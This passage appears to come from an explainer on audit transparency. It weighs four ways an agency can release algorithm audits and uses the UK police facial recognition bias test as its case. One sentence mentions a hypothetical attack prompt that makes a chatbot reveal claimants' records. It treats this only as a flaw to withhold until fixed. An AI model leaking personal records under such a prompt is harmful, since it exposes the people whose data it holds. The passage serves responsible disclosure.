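| What the agency releases | Risk of gaming or attack | What the public can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The full report | Highest, if it describes weaknesses that someone can exploit | Check the method, the numbers and the conclusions |
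| A summary | Low | Learn the main conclusion, as worded by whoever wrote the summary |
| A confidential report to a regulator or legislature | Very low, apart from leaks | Nothing directly; it has to rely on the recipient to act |
| A register entry stating that an audit took place | Almost none | Find out what to ask for, and whom to ask |

**Publishing the full report** was safe in the British case. Suspects can't change their ethnicity or age to avoid a match, and anyone could guess without the report that a hat and sunglasses might help. The laboratory tested the software on a separate set of photographs, so the results don't reveal how to break into the police database. Publishing the photographs would have been a mistake, because suppliers could then train their algorithms on them. The laboratory reuses the photographs and had already tested another company's algorithm on them.

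The case for withholding the current threshold is also weak, because a suspect can't calculate a similarity score without the software and the custody photograph. If the police published the threshold, the public could look up the corresponding error rates in the laboratory's report, which makes it the most useful number the police still keep secret.

If a full report contains working attacks, such as a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal claimants' records, the agency can leave them out until the developers have fixed the flaw.

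A summary can leave out the numbers readers need to judge a bad result. The Home Office published its *Summary* on the same day as the full report, so readers can compare them. The *Summary* states that the algorithm finds the right person over 99% of the time. It gives no figure for the bias, which it describes as a higher chance of wrongly including some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Someone who read only the *Summary* would not learn which groups these were, or that the rates differed by a factor of more than 100 in the test.

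An audit summary can also leave readers unsure what the auditors examined. Computer Weekly found it unclear whether any of the ICO's recommendations to South Wales Police concerned how the force chooses people for its live facial recognition watch lists. To prevent both problems, the auditor should write the summary, list the questions the audit covered, and give error rates wherever it gives success rates.

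**A confidential report to a regulator** would have been the quickest way to get outside scrutiny. The Home Office could have sent the ICO the draft findings in March 2024 without revealing anything to criminals. Confidential reporting is the right minimum for classified systems and unfixed security flaws. But a regulator may be slow, short of staff or reluctant to embarrass a ministry it works with, and the public can't tell whether it is acting on the report. The regulator should have a deadline for stating publicly whether the agency has fixed the problem, even if it can't describe the problem. Reporting to a legislature has similar limits, although opposition members have more reason to press for an answer.

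**A register entry** reveals the least. An entry in April 2025 stating that the National Physical Laboratory had delivered a report on the fairness of the police's algorithm would have disclosed no findings, but the ICO, journalists and members of parliament would have known there was a report to ask for. However, an agency could use the entry as a seal of approval. For example, the Cognitec algorithm could accurately have been called "independently tested" the whole time its results were secret. An entry should therefore say who did the audit, what it covered, when it ended, whether the system met the criteria and when the results will be published.

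The timing of publication also affects how much attention results get. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* describes the laboratory's report as tucked into an announcement about expanding police use of the technology. If the publication date were fixed before the test began, the agency could not choose when to release the results.

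An agency can use more than one of the four. For a system like the police database, it could register the test when it signs the contract, send the regulator the first findings as soon as they arrive, and publish the full report within, say, three months of receiving the final version. On that schedule, the ICO would have known of the bias before the police chiefs raised the threshold, and could have asked them why they lowered it again. The public would have had the report by July 2025.
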